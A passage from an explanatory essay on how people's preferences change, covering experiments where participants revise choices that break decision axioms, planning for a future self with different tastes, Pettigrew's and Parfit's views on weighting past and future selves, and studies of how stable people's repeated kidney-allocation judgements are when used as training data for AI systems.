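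The study's 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at diagrams of six axioms and decided whether to let each rule choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves. They also saw the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent. They then answered 33 lottery questions that the researchers had picked to produce violations. The violation rate was 30 per cent among people who had accepted an axiom and 24 per cent among those who had not, which is not a significant difference.

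Finally, the computer showed them every case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Their answers could affect their pay.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
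| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Consistency means choosing the same lottery whenever the same pair comes up. Under the rule about irrelevant alternatives, someone who picks meat from a menu of meat, fish and vegetables should also pick it when only meat and fish are on offer. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one shouldn't change which of them a person prefers. Branch independence means that if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part in both with the same new one shouldn't change the person's preference either.

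Some students told Agranov and Ortoleva that they varied their answers on purpose. If many people wanted variety as a policy, they should have refused the consistency rule, but 85 per cent accepted it. Stochastic dominance is more puzzling because people left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved, even though it was the most popular axiom, with 90 per cent acceptance. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that tiredness played a part. In a version where keeping one's own choice cost a dollar, people left 33 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 per cent of their last.

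### Later tests of the same idea

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data behind the 47 per cent average, allowing for each person having answered many questions. People changed their choices to fit an axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants revised 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference appeared again, but most violations were left unrevised. 51 per cent of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them didn't understand it.

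The reanalysis doesn't establish Bayle and colleagues' conclusion that people who violate independence are better described as rejecting it than as making a mistake. A person may leave a conflict unresolved because they reject the axiom or because they can't follow the explanation, as the paper suggests for the more complex axioms. The comparison for consistency used only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, too few to detect much.

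Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design more thoroughly. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the axioms look good by comparison, and let people revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one question, both lotteries offered a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first was better because it also offered a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent in the second. However, if the number drawn was between 81 and 100, the first paid nothing and the second paid €30. Someone who dreads regretting their choice in that case might choose the worse lottery on purpose.

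They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up accepting it, and as intentional if the person kept the choices and ended up rejecting it. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck could hardly have found this, because they showed conflicts only to people who had already accepted the axiom. Together, the two results suggest that what people endorse depends on which reasons they consider when they reflect. The same difficulty arose in deciding where to ask Ben whether he approves.

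### Endorsement, tidiness or obedience

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, went further in checking why people revise their choices. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same options in up to seven ways. A two-stage gamble, for example, could reappear as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When two answers conflicted, the student said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, and could then change either answer, both or neither. About half of the screens comparing two answers were placebos, in which the answers already agreed.

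The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised conflicting answers to be consistent 46 per cent of the time. They changed their answers on only 1.9 per cent of the placebos. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between presentations fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and circular rankings fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. Yet when asked beforehand, just over half of the students had said they could imagine preferring three prizes in a circle.

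The placebos show that students didn't change answers merely because someone asked them to look again. They can't rule out deference, though, because only the real conflicts hinted to students that something was wrong. Only about 1 per cent of the reasons students gave for revising were that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit this. Better evidence against deference is that students kept breaking one rule, which required them to make the same later choice whether or not they had first turned down a safe investment. The violation rate was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end, although the procedure put the same pressure on students as for the other rules.

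The opposite rules in the earlier study offer another check, since a wish to please or to look consistent should lead people to follow them too. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an opposite rule in 20 per cent of conflicts. If people obey any rule they have accepted at that rate, obedience explains 20 of the 47 percentage points for the axioms and leaves 27 unexplained. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test for independence with 500 people online, the figure was 31 per cent for both the axiom and its opposite, so revision in that test is no evidence of endorsement. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test were also about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those with higher scores did each about equally often. That pattern would fit deference, although the researchers mention other explanations, such as using the rule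 to settle a hard choice.

If people revised their answers only to look consistent, settling each conflict by tossing a coin, they would become consistent within a session but wouldn't agree any better with their own answers a few weeks later. Benjamin and colleagues found that agreement between the two sessions was 68.1 per cent for first answers and 72.2 per cent for revised ones. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Revision seems to bring people closer to stable preferences, though more than a fifth of their revised answers still differed between sessions.

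When students explained why they had revised, they said in 45.7 per cent of their answers that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38.4 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat the second reason as a better understanding of an existing preference, but the questioning could also have created a new one. The data don't distinguish the two.

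Even if a revision shows that a person sincerely endorses a preference, it doesn't show whether the change of preference was legitimate. Suppose Ben accepts the group's rule against contact with outsiders but phones his mother every Sunday. If an experimenter showed him the conflict, he might well say the calls were a mistake and stop making them.

### A model of deliberate change

In the experiments, people judge their own choices, whereas Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, ask whether an observer who sees only choices could tell that someone had changed their preferences deliberately. A change is deliberate, in their sense, if the person knows what triggered it and considers the new behaviour better than the old.

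In their main example, an employer compares job candidates by education, experience and gender. Each candidate is a list of values, x, and another list, m(t), has a 1 for every attribute that matters to her at time t and a 0 for every attribute that doesn't. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, written x ∘ m(t), blanks out whatever she ignores. Her preferences then follow the rule

x is at least as good as y at time t if and only if x ∘ m(t) ≥ y ∘ m(t)

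where ≥ stands for a fixed ranking of such lists. The ranking never changes, so her preferences can change only when an attribute starts or stops mattering. Between one period and the next she becomes aware of some attributes, and for each of these she decides whether it should count. She makes the decision by a meta-preference, a fixed ranking of the possible sets of relevant attributes. If she realises that gender has been influencing her and disapproves, she stops counting it. The meta-preference is a formal relative of Frankfurt's second-order desires.

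A preference reversal would refute the model if no change in the relevant attributes could explain it. If only experience matters to the employer in both years, she can't favour more of it in one year and less in the next. The diner who tires of meat also contradicts the model, unless some other attribute of the dishes has started or stopped mattering to her. Under the model, a mere change of taste is therefore not deliberate.

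The second is a change of mind without new awareness. Suppose the employer counts only experience, then starts to count education and gender as well, and later drops gender but keeps education. When she added both, she could have added education alone. If she now thinks experience and education are the best combination, she should have chosen it then, so her choices contradict the model. The model does allow her to go from counting only experience to counting only education, and later to count all three, because gender is a new consideration.

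This second restriction seems too strict for people who learn by trying things out. An employer who adopts two criteria, sees how they work and drops one on reflection looks like a good example of deliberate change, but the model excludes her case. The participants who corrected their lottery choices did something similar.

The test also requires the observer to know every attribute of every option and the person's full ranking in each period, including ties. Ties matter because an employer who is indifferent between two candidates of different races may be ignoring race on principle, or she may be taking it into account and thinking that it makes no difference. Boissonnet and colleagues point out that two such employers can react quite differently when they hear about an affirmative action policy, even though their earlier choices were identical. The model also doesn't allow for random error,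 so a single slip could refute it or be mistaken for a change of preference.

Even perfect data would leave legitimacy open. Suppose that Anna at first judges music by whether it is catchy and short. Her course makes her aware of how intricate a piece is, and she starts to count that. Later she notices how much length had put her off, and stops counting it. Ben at first judges people by whether they are kind and funny. The group makes him aware of who belongs to it, and he starts to count that. Later he stops caring whether people are funny. Writing 1 for an attribute that matters and 0 for one that doesn't, both records read

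(1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1), then (1, 0, 1)

and both can satisfy the model. The observer can conclude that each person behaves as if a stable meta-preference guided the changes, but not where that meta-preference came from or who brought each attribute to their attention. In the model, two people with the same preferences and meta-preference can end up with opposing views because they became aware of the same attributes in a different order. Whoever controls that order can steer a person a long way while every step still counts as deliberate.

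## Choosing now for a future self who wants something else

Clara has just finished university and wants to work for a housing charity, but a bank has offered her a job. She would happily work at the bank for two years, save money and then move to the charity. But she has watched several friends join the bank with the same plan and never leave, and she expects that in two years she will want to stay too. Decision theorists usually advise people to maximise expected utility. Clara can't follow that advice until she decides whether to use her present utilities or the ones she will have in two years.

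### Three ways to plan

Clara makes up to three decisions. She first chooses between the bank and the charity. If she joins the bank, she can immediately sign a contract that forces her to leave after two years. The contract has a fee that lowers her utility by 1 unit. If she doesn't sign, she decides after two years whether to leave.

| Outcome | Utility by her present tastes | Utility by her tastes in two years |
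|---|---|---|
| Charity at once | 5 | – |
| Bank, then leaves freely | 8 | 3 |
| Bank, then leaves under contract | 7 | 2 |
| Bank for good | 1 | 9 |

A naive planner picks the plan that looks best today and assumes she will follow it. Clara joins the bank planning to leave, so she sees no need for the contract. Two years later she prefers to stay, and ends up with the outcome she originally ranked last.

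A committed planner foresees this and signs the contract, which gives her 7 by her present tastes.

A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last decision and considers only plans that she would carry out. If nobody offers a contract, she knows that joining the bank means staying there, so she goes straight to the charity and gets 5. If the contract is available, she signs it too, and would for any fee below 3.

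*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) described these strategies for someone spending a fixed stock of savings, who may abandon a plan for the same reason as a present-biased person. Valuing champagne more as the day for drinking it gets closer can upset a plan, but looking forward to it on a certain day because it is your birthday doesn't. In Peter Hammond's 1976 example, which is closer to Clara's case, a person would like to try a drug and then stop, but once addicted will prefer to carry on.

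Foresight without a contract doesn't always change what people do. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* mentions a special case, which Pollak found in 1968, where naive and sophisticated savers behave alike. Suppose someone with wealth W values spending over three periods at

ln c₁ + a ln c₂ + b ln c₃

and knows that her later self will divide whatever remains, R, in proportions she dislikes. Whatever those proportions are, the plan is worth ln c₁ + (a + b) ln R plus a constant. The best first-period spending is therefore W/(1 + a + b) in either case. The sophisticated saver knows that her later self will divide the money badly, but saving more or less wouldn't help.

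The naive plan fails only by Clara's present tastes. By her later tastes it gives her 9, the best result in the table.

### If Clara is going to learn something

Suppose Clara is less sure of her future and thinks there is an even chance that she will want to stay at the bank. If the reason would be a change of taste, staying is still worth 1 to her now. Joining without a contract is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5

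and she should pay for the contract, which gives her 7.

But perhaps she just doesn't know whether the work would suit her. If it does, staying is worth 10, and if it doesn't, staying is worth −8. The two are equally likely, so staying is again worth 1 on average. After two years she will know, and will stay only if the work suits her. Joining without a contract is now worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9

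The contract would leave her 2 worse off, 1 from the fee and 1 from the expected loss of having to leave a job she has discovered she likes. If she mistakes the learning for a change of taste, she will pay the fee to overrule her better-informed future self. The naive planner gets this case right because she joins the bank without signing the contract and acts on what she finds out.

Her forecast of her own behaviour is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to decide whether to sign. If she were certain that she would want to stay, as in the first example, that would suggest a change of taste, because a consistent learner can't be sure in advance that news will reverse her ranking.

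Other kinds of change call for weaker protection. If a bonus might briefly make Clara want to stay, a month's delay before the decision would be enough. If she might forget to give notice, she needs a reminder.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

Clara could at least put numbers on her possible futures. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that this is impossible for some choices. Paul's main example is having a first child. Only becoming a parent can teach someone what being a parent is like for them, and doing so is also likely to change their core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both.

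To choose by expected utility, a would-be parent has to put a value on parenthood. Paul holds that this value depends heavily on what the experience would be like, which people normally judge by imagining themselves in the situation. A would-be parent can't do this, so they have no basis for assigning the value. Statistics about other parents are too coarse to show how any one person will find parenthood, and Paul thinks that relying on them would make the choice inauthentic. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that the answer to that question doesn't come from imagining the outcome either, so it fails Paul's own test of authenticity.

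Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the unknown utility as another uncertainty. If 40 per cent of parents who were once much like you put the value of parenthood at 2, and 60 per cent put it at 4, you can set its expected utility at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

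Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli point out that a person may be able to choose without knowing what the experience will be like. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.40, money 0.35 and the experience itself 0.25. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so each option gets half of money's weight. Having a child then scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, even if the experience is dreadful, and not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. Strohmaier and Messerli write that this works whenever the experience has a weight below one half. That condition is not enough, because the other considerations can conflict. If money counted fully against a child, the known scores would be 0.40 for having one and 0.35 for not, and the choice would depend on the experience.

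These replies deal better with ignorance than with change. A parent who reports a value of 4 may have discovered a taste they always had, and then a similar childless person can use the figure as evidence about their own tastes. But if parenthood created the taste, the figure only predicts how a future self will rate a life that the present self may still rate at 1, and the childless person still has to decide whose rating to use.

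### Adding up the selves

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, described a prudent life as one that best coordinates and satisfies a person's past, present and future desires. Pettigrew turns a similar idea into a formula, by treating a person as a group whose members are their selves at different times. If the result of an option is certain, its value is

V = α₁ × past utility + α₂ × present utility + α₃ × future utility

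where the weights α add up to 1. If the result is uncertain, the chooser averages over the possibilities, using their present beliefs about how likely each one is. The future utility belongs to the self who would exist if the person took that option.

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then rate police work at 10. Suppose she ignores her past self, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her future self the remaining 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. For example, police work is worth 5.8 if α is 0.6, but only 4.4 if α is 0.8.

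The choice also depends on what counts as a separate utility. Suppose Clara joined the bank without a contract and has found that the work suits her, so staying is worth 10. If she gave equal weight to this and her old estimate of 1, staying would score 5.5, and she would leave for the charity, which is worth 8, despite what she had learned. Pettigrew avoids this by requiring the chooser to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of their selves cares about. Both of Clara's selves agree that staying is worth 10 if the work suits her. The level of detail can reverse a decision. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 if the description omits whether she is an introvert and 0 if it includes this, while not adopting scores 1 either way.

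A passing impulse shouldn't count as a new self either. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. On Pettigrew's reading, Bill shouldn't send for one, because his values haven't changed and fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda found faith on a trip to the Vatican, shortly before a fatal car accident. Her request would sound the same to a nurse, but she may call the priest because her values really have changed.

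### Whether the selves share a scale

Aneri's result depends on her future police self's 10 meaning the same as a 10 would have meant to her before. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, normally makes no difference to what they should choose. But if we halve her future police self's utilities, the 10 becomes a 5, and the police option can't beat conservation at any weight α above zero on her present self. If we subtract 4 instead, the threshold for α falls from 5/7 to 1/3. The constant matters because her future police self exists under only one of the options.

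One way to compare how much different selves value things is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that if someone imagined an even worse outcome, they would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more, because everything between their worst and best outcomes would move up the scale.

Pettigrew proposes measuring changes in value against differences that the person already understands. After becoming a police officer, Aneri might say that she values police work more than she used to, by as much as the old gap between conservation work and unemployment. If that gap was 7 and her old utility for police work was 3, her new utility for it is 3 + 7 = 10. Two such judgements are enough to fix the whole scale, provided that they are about outcomes her later self doesn't value equally.

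This requires her to remember accurately how much she used to value things, and Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that people can. The officer can also make the comparison only by looking back, but Aneri needs the number before she joins. She could ask serving officers how their own values changed, but then she would have to compare utilities between people as well as between selves.

### Who sets the weights

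Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on the weights we give our past and future selves, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. A past self may deserve some weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present one. Someone who spent years practising to be a musician and now wants to study physics may reasonably give some weight to the old ambition. Pettigrew also gives more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories and values.

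Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the choice then depends mostly on the weights given to different selves. Fernando, one of Pettigrew's characters, can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but expects to want the money for himself when he retires. If selves with values similar to his current ones get more weight, he should commit. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to become generous. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri suggests giving morally better values more weight, which the formula allows but does not require.

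Pettigrew also raises a problem for equal weights. Suppose that fighting an oppressive system has a value of 5 for each of someone's past, present and future selves, while giving in and learning to love the system has values of 3, 3 and 10. With equal weights, giving in has the higher average, 5.33 compared with 5. Pettigrew suggests that one might give no weight to a self with impermissible values, and less weight to a self whose values are far from the present ones.

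Neither remedy depends on how the values changed. Consider again Anna, who came to love classical music through a school course, and Ben, whose new friends used lies and sleep deprivation to win his devotion. Suppose that Ben's group only wants him to tend its garden, so his new values are harmless. If both changes have utilities of 3, 3 and 10, against 5, 5 and 5 for staying the same, and both people's values move equally far, the formula treats the course and the group alike. To get a different answer for Ben, someone would have to decide before doing the sum that the group's methods made the change illegitimate, and give his future self less weight for that reason.

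Ben's later approval can't settle the matter, because the group produced that approval too. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the same difficulty with governments that nudge citizens towards life-changing decisions.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

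The person who received a promise can usually release the one who made it, unless something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the nobleman is clear-headed. Parfit thinks his wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man, and the middle-aged one is at most his later self. On this view, a person's survival is a matter of degree and depends on connections of memory, character and intention. Parfit says the view makes her response more plausible, but doesn't claim it proves her right.

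If the later self is too separate from the young man to release her, it is also harder to see why the young man was entitled to give away an inheritance that the later self would otherwise receive.

The example may also persuade people partly because they admire the young man's ideals. Suppose a selfish young nobleman made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and then became generous in middle age. The reasoning about separate selves would be the same, but few people would want her to keep the promise.

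Suppose instead that the original nobleman keeps his ideals but learns that the document would leave the peasants with plots too small to live on. If his wife held him to it, she would defeat the purpose of the promise. He should have asked her to refuse only if he stopped caring about the peasants. She would then have to judge whether he had learned something about farming or was looking for an excuse to keep the land.

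## Repeated moral judgements as training data: the kidney-allocation studies

The nobleman's wife could at least draw on years of marriage to judge why he had changed his mind. An AI system that learns someone's moral views from their choices usually has no other evidence, and the choices often come from a single sitting.

Developers train AI systems on choices partly because people find it natural to compare two options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people say which of two responses they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to these judgements, then adjust the model so that its responses score highly. Researchers have proposed similar methods for moral decisions, such as which patient should get a scarce kidney. As Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, surveys of moral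 preferences almost always question each person only once.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the answers reflect preferences at all, for example by repeating questions across sessions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent people from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts can depend on whose answers count, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers are better. The people removed may hold different views from the rest, and a smaller group can produce a different majority by chance.

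### Ten sessions with a few dozen people

Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Over two weeks, participants took part in up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons each, and the same six comparisons appeared in every session. Only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second answered enough questions for the analysis.

When one patient was clearly ahead, people gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. They departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 15 per cent of the time on the comparisons that divided participants most. Few of these departures can have been accidental selections, because when a window in the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time.

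### A larger study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with far more people. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes, with an average of 45 hours between them.

Eight features described each patient: number of child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected weekly working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session again had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

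Two of the six comparisons were meant to be easy. In one, the transplant would give patient A 15 more years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven features favoured B, who had two children, no convictions and seven years on the waiting list. In two harder comparisons, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four features.

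Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match their most common answer. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and least often on the two easy ones.

This measure makes people look steadier than the reversal rates in Birnbaum's studies would. If someone picks patient A in eight answers out of ten, her instability is 20 per cent, but 16 of the 45 pairs of her answers disagree, a reversal rate of 36 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin to answer the same comparison six times would have an average instability of only 34 per cent, because the "usual" answer is whichever came up more often.

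### Measuring how people decide

To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. A model of this kind builds the utility gap between two patients out of their features:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

Here A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F, and β_F is the weight that the person gives it. The models from two sessions then predicted the person's answers to 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is

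(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 0.8 if the two models agree on 90 per cent of comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance. Model stability fell slightly as the time between the two sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Model entropy measures how widely a person spreads their attention over the features. If p_k is feature k's share of the total importance in the fitted model, then

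entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

It is 0 for someone who looks at a single feature, and ln 8, or about 2.08, for someone who weighs all eight equally.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants into four groups at the median of each kind of stability, and proposed a mechanism of change for each group.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Entropy | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
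| Stable | Stable | 147 | Starts low and falls | Relying more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Starts higher and falls | The same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stays high | Little change, but weighing many features makes answers waver |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stays highest | Reweighting the features, or answering more randomly |

The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their answers. Neural networks trained separately on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but it did worse than the personal models in all four groups.

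### What fixed preferences would look like

Two session models fitted to 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if the person's preferences stay the same, so a difference between them isn't enough to show that the person changed their mind.

Boerstler and colleagues measured part of this effect. They invented a chooser who always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of elderly dependants, and settles any remaining ties by going down a fixed list of other criteria. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser's answers agreed on only 89 per cent of comparisons. For real people in the second study, the figure was 80 to 83 per cent, depending on the type of model. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide.

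Unlike real people, the invented chooser never makes a mistake. A better baseline would be someone with fixed preferences whose answers are as noisy as the participants'. Keswani and colleagues don't provide one either, since their formula only corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance.

We can work out roughly what such a person's results would look like. Suppose she weighs the eight features in the same way at every session and chooses by the logistic rule, and the differences between patients follow independent bell curves on a common scale. By the usual large-sample approximation, the models from two of her sessions will disagree on this share of new comparisons:

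arccos(1 / (1 + 7/(60ws²))) / π

The 7 is one less than the number of features, 60 is the number of answers per session, s is the standard deviation of the utility gap, and w is the average of P(A) × P(B). If she reverses her answer to a typical comparison 15 per cent of the time, w is 0.075 and s is about 5, so the models agree on about 89 per cent of comparisons. If she reverses it 30 per cent of the time, they agree on about 82 per cent. With chance agreement at 50 per cent, her model stability would be 0.78 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, even though she never changed her mind. The approximation overstates agreement for samples as small as 60, so the true figures would probably be lower.

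Differences in noise could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table. Response stability and model stability were correlated at 0.65, which is unsurprising if people with noisier responses both contradict themselves more and give the researchers worse data to fit. Noise can also raise the estimated entropy, because features a person ignores will seem to matter a little.

The evidence that the least stable group reweighted the features is weaker than it looks. In this group, a measure called model shift rose steeply over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But model shift is a running total of the squared changes in the features' importance from one session to the next, so it can never fall. It rises for anyone whose fitted model varies between sessions, and fastest for people with the noisiest answers.

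The difference in prediction error is ambiguous for a similar reason. No model can predict random departures from a fixed preference. If one person departs from her preference 20 per cent of the time and another does so 4 per cent of the time, even perfect models will have error rates 16 points apart.

### Close calls

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it was related to how people made their decisions. People changed their answers more often when the two patients scored nearly equally under the weights they gave each feature, when they used more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide.

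Ordinary choice noise would also produce the links with difficulty and response time. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, people err more often and take longer when the options are close. The result is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

Developers can't solve the problem by leaving out the close calls because, as Boerstler and colleagues note, these comparisons reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Nearly everyone would favour a patient who is ahead on seven features out of eight, so that choice reveals little about how many years of waiting someone thinks a child dependant is worth.

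### Better evidence of change

The decline in model agreement over time is harder to explain by noise alone, since steady noise, unlike change, doesn't accumulate. But the correlation of −0.12 is small, and time accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The correlation also pools pairs of sessions from different people, and those who left longer gaps between sessions may have been less careful.

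Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, its error grew significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. The regression in their appendix implies that the error rose by roughly half a point to 4 points between the 10th and the 60th question after training. In the most stable group, it rose by up to 2 points. Some people's preferences may well have changed, but growing carelessness would also raise the error. The increases are also small compared with the 16-point gap between the groups.

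The fall in entropy among people with stable answers has at least two explanations, both of which Keswani and colleagues discuss. People may have grown tired and looked only at the features they cared about most. Or, as Hoeffler and Ariely's work suggests, they may have simplified a complicated approach with practice. A developer should prefer the early answers if people grew tired, because they were still considering everything then, and the later answers if they had reached a settled view.

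Timing might help tell these apart. Tiredness from a 22-minute session should wear off in two days, so it would make entropy fall during each session and recover by the start of the next. A settled view should keep entropy low from one session to the next, but so could boredom with the whole study.

The participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the fitted models was largest in the two groups with stable answers, and Keswani and colleagues think this is because people reported using more features than they did. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead. Still, some people may endorse considerations that their quick, consistent choices leave out, and an AI system trained on those choices would leave them out too.

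### Comparing answers within and between sessions

The design permits a more direct test because each of the six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so researchers could use the true-and-error model to estimate error separately from change. The 404 participants completed at least 1,662 sessions, which gives nearly 10,000 within-session pairs before excluding answers with unusual response times.

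Keswani and colleagues instead pool all of a person's answers to each comparison, and neither the article nor its appendix reports separate reversal rates within and between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues also showed comparisons twice per session in their second study, but they too give a single stability figure for each comparison. A response stability of 0.8 can therefore describe someone whose unusual answers all came in one session, which suggests a change of view, or someone whose unusual answers were scattered over several, which looks more like error. The published version of *Moral Change or Noise?* links to a public dataset, and readers could calculate both rates from it if it includes individual answers labelled by session.

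Such estimates would be much more precise for groups than for individuals. Someone who attended all five sessions provides only 30 within-session pairs, and if she reversed her answer in a fifth of them, the standard error of her reversal rate would be about 7 percentage points. Some reversals may also reflect indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose a different one each time while following a stable policy. The choice still matters to the patients, so a system that helps to allocate kidneys would need to recognise when a person sees a tie.

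Other surveys suggest that the within-session rate could be high. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight political-science studies in which people chose between, for example, two candidates with randomly assigned attributes. When asked to make the same choice again a few minutes later, people gave the same answer about 77 per cent of the time. In a separate survey with a gap of about a week, the figure was 79.5 per cent, so the longer gap did not obviously reduce agreement. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found an average within-survey reversal rate of 23 per cent across 53 surveys. They attribute much of it to randomness in how people make decisions.

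A reversal rate of 23 per cent corresponds to an error rate of about 13 per cent, which is within the kidney study's range of 6 to 20 per cent. Noise within sessions could therefore account for most of the instability in the kidney answers. But the political surveys used different questions and different people. Clayton and colleagues also found that reliability hardly depended on what the options contained, whereas in the kidney study it clearly did, perhaps because the easy comparisons were so lopsided.

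### Asking people why

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. They conclude that choices alone don't reveal why a particular person changed, even when collected over several sessions. The reason affects which training method is suitable, since favouring recent answers suits real changes and discounting noisy answers suits random error. The within-session pairs could help show how much changed, but not why.

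They propose collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. A system could ask participants why they gave an answer, show them where they had contradicted themselves, and let them comment on what it should aim for. Suppose a participant's later choices no longer depend on the patients' criminal records. She might explain that she has decided a conviction shouldn't affect medical care, or admit that she had stopped reading that line. A developer would have good reason to train on her later answers in the first case and her earlier ones in the second.

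Her explanation could also be wrong. In the choice-blindness experiments, people readily gave reasons for preferring faces they had rejected. A developer could test her explanation with new comparisons between patients who differ mainly in their criminal records. If she has decided that convictions shouldn't count, they should have little effect on these choices, even when she is rested and the screen draws attention to them.

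## Algorithms that track a moving preference

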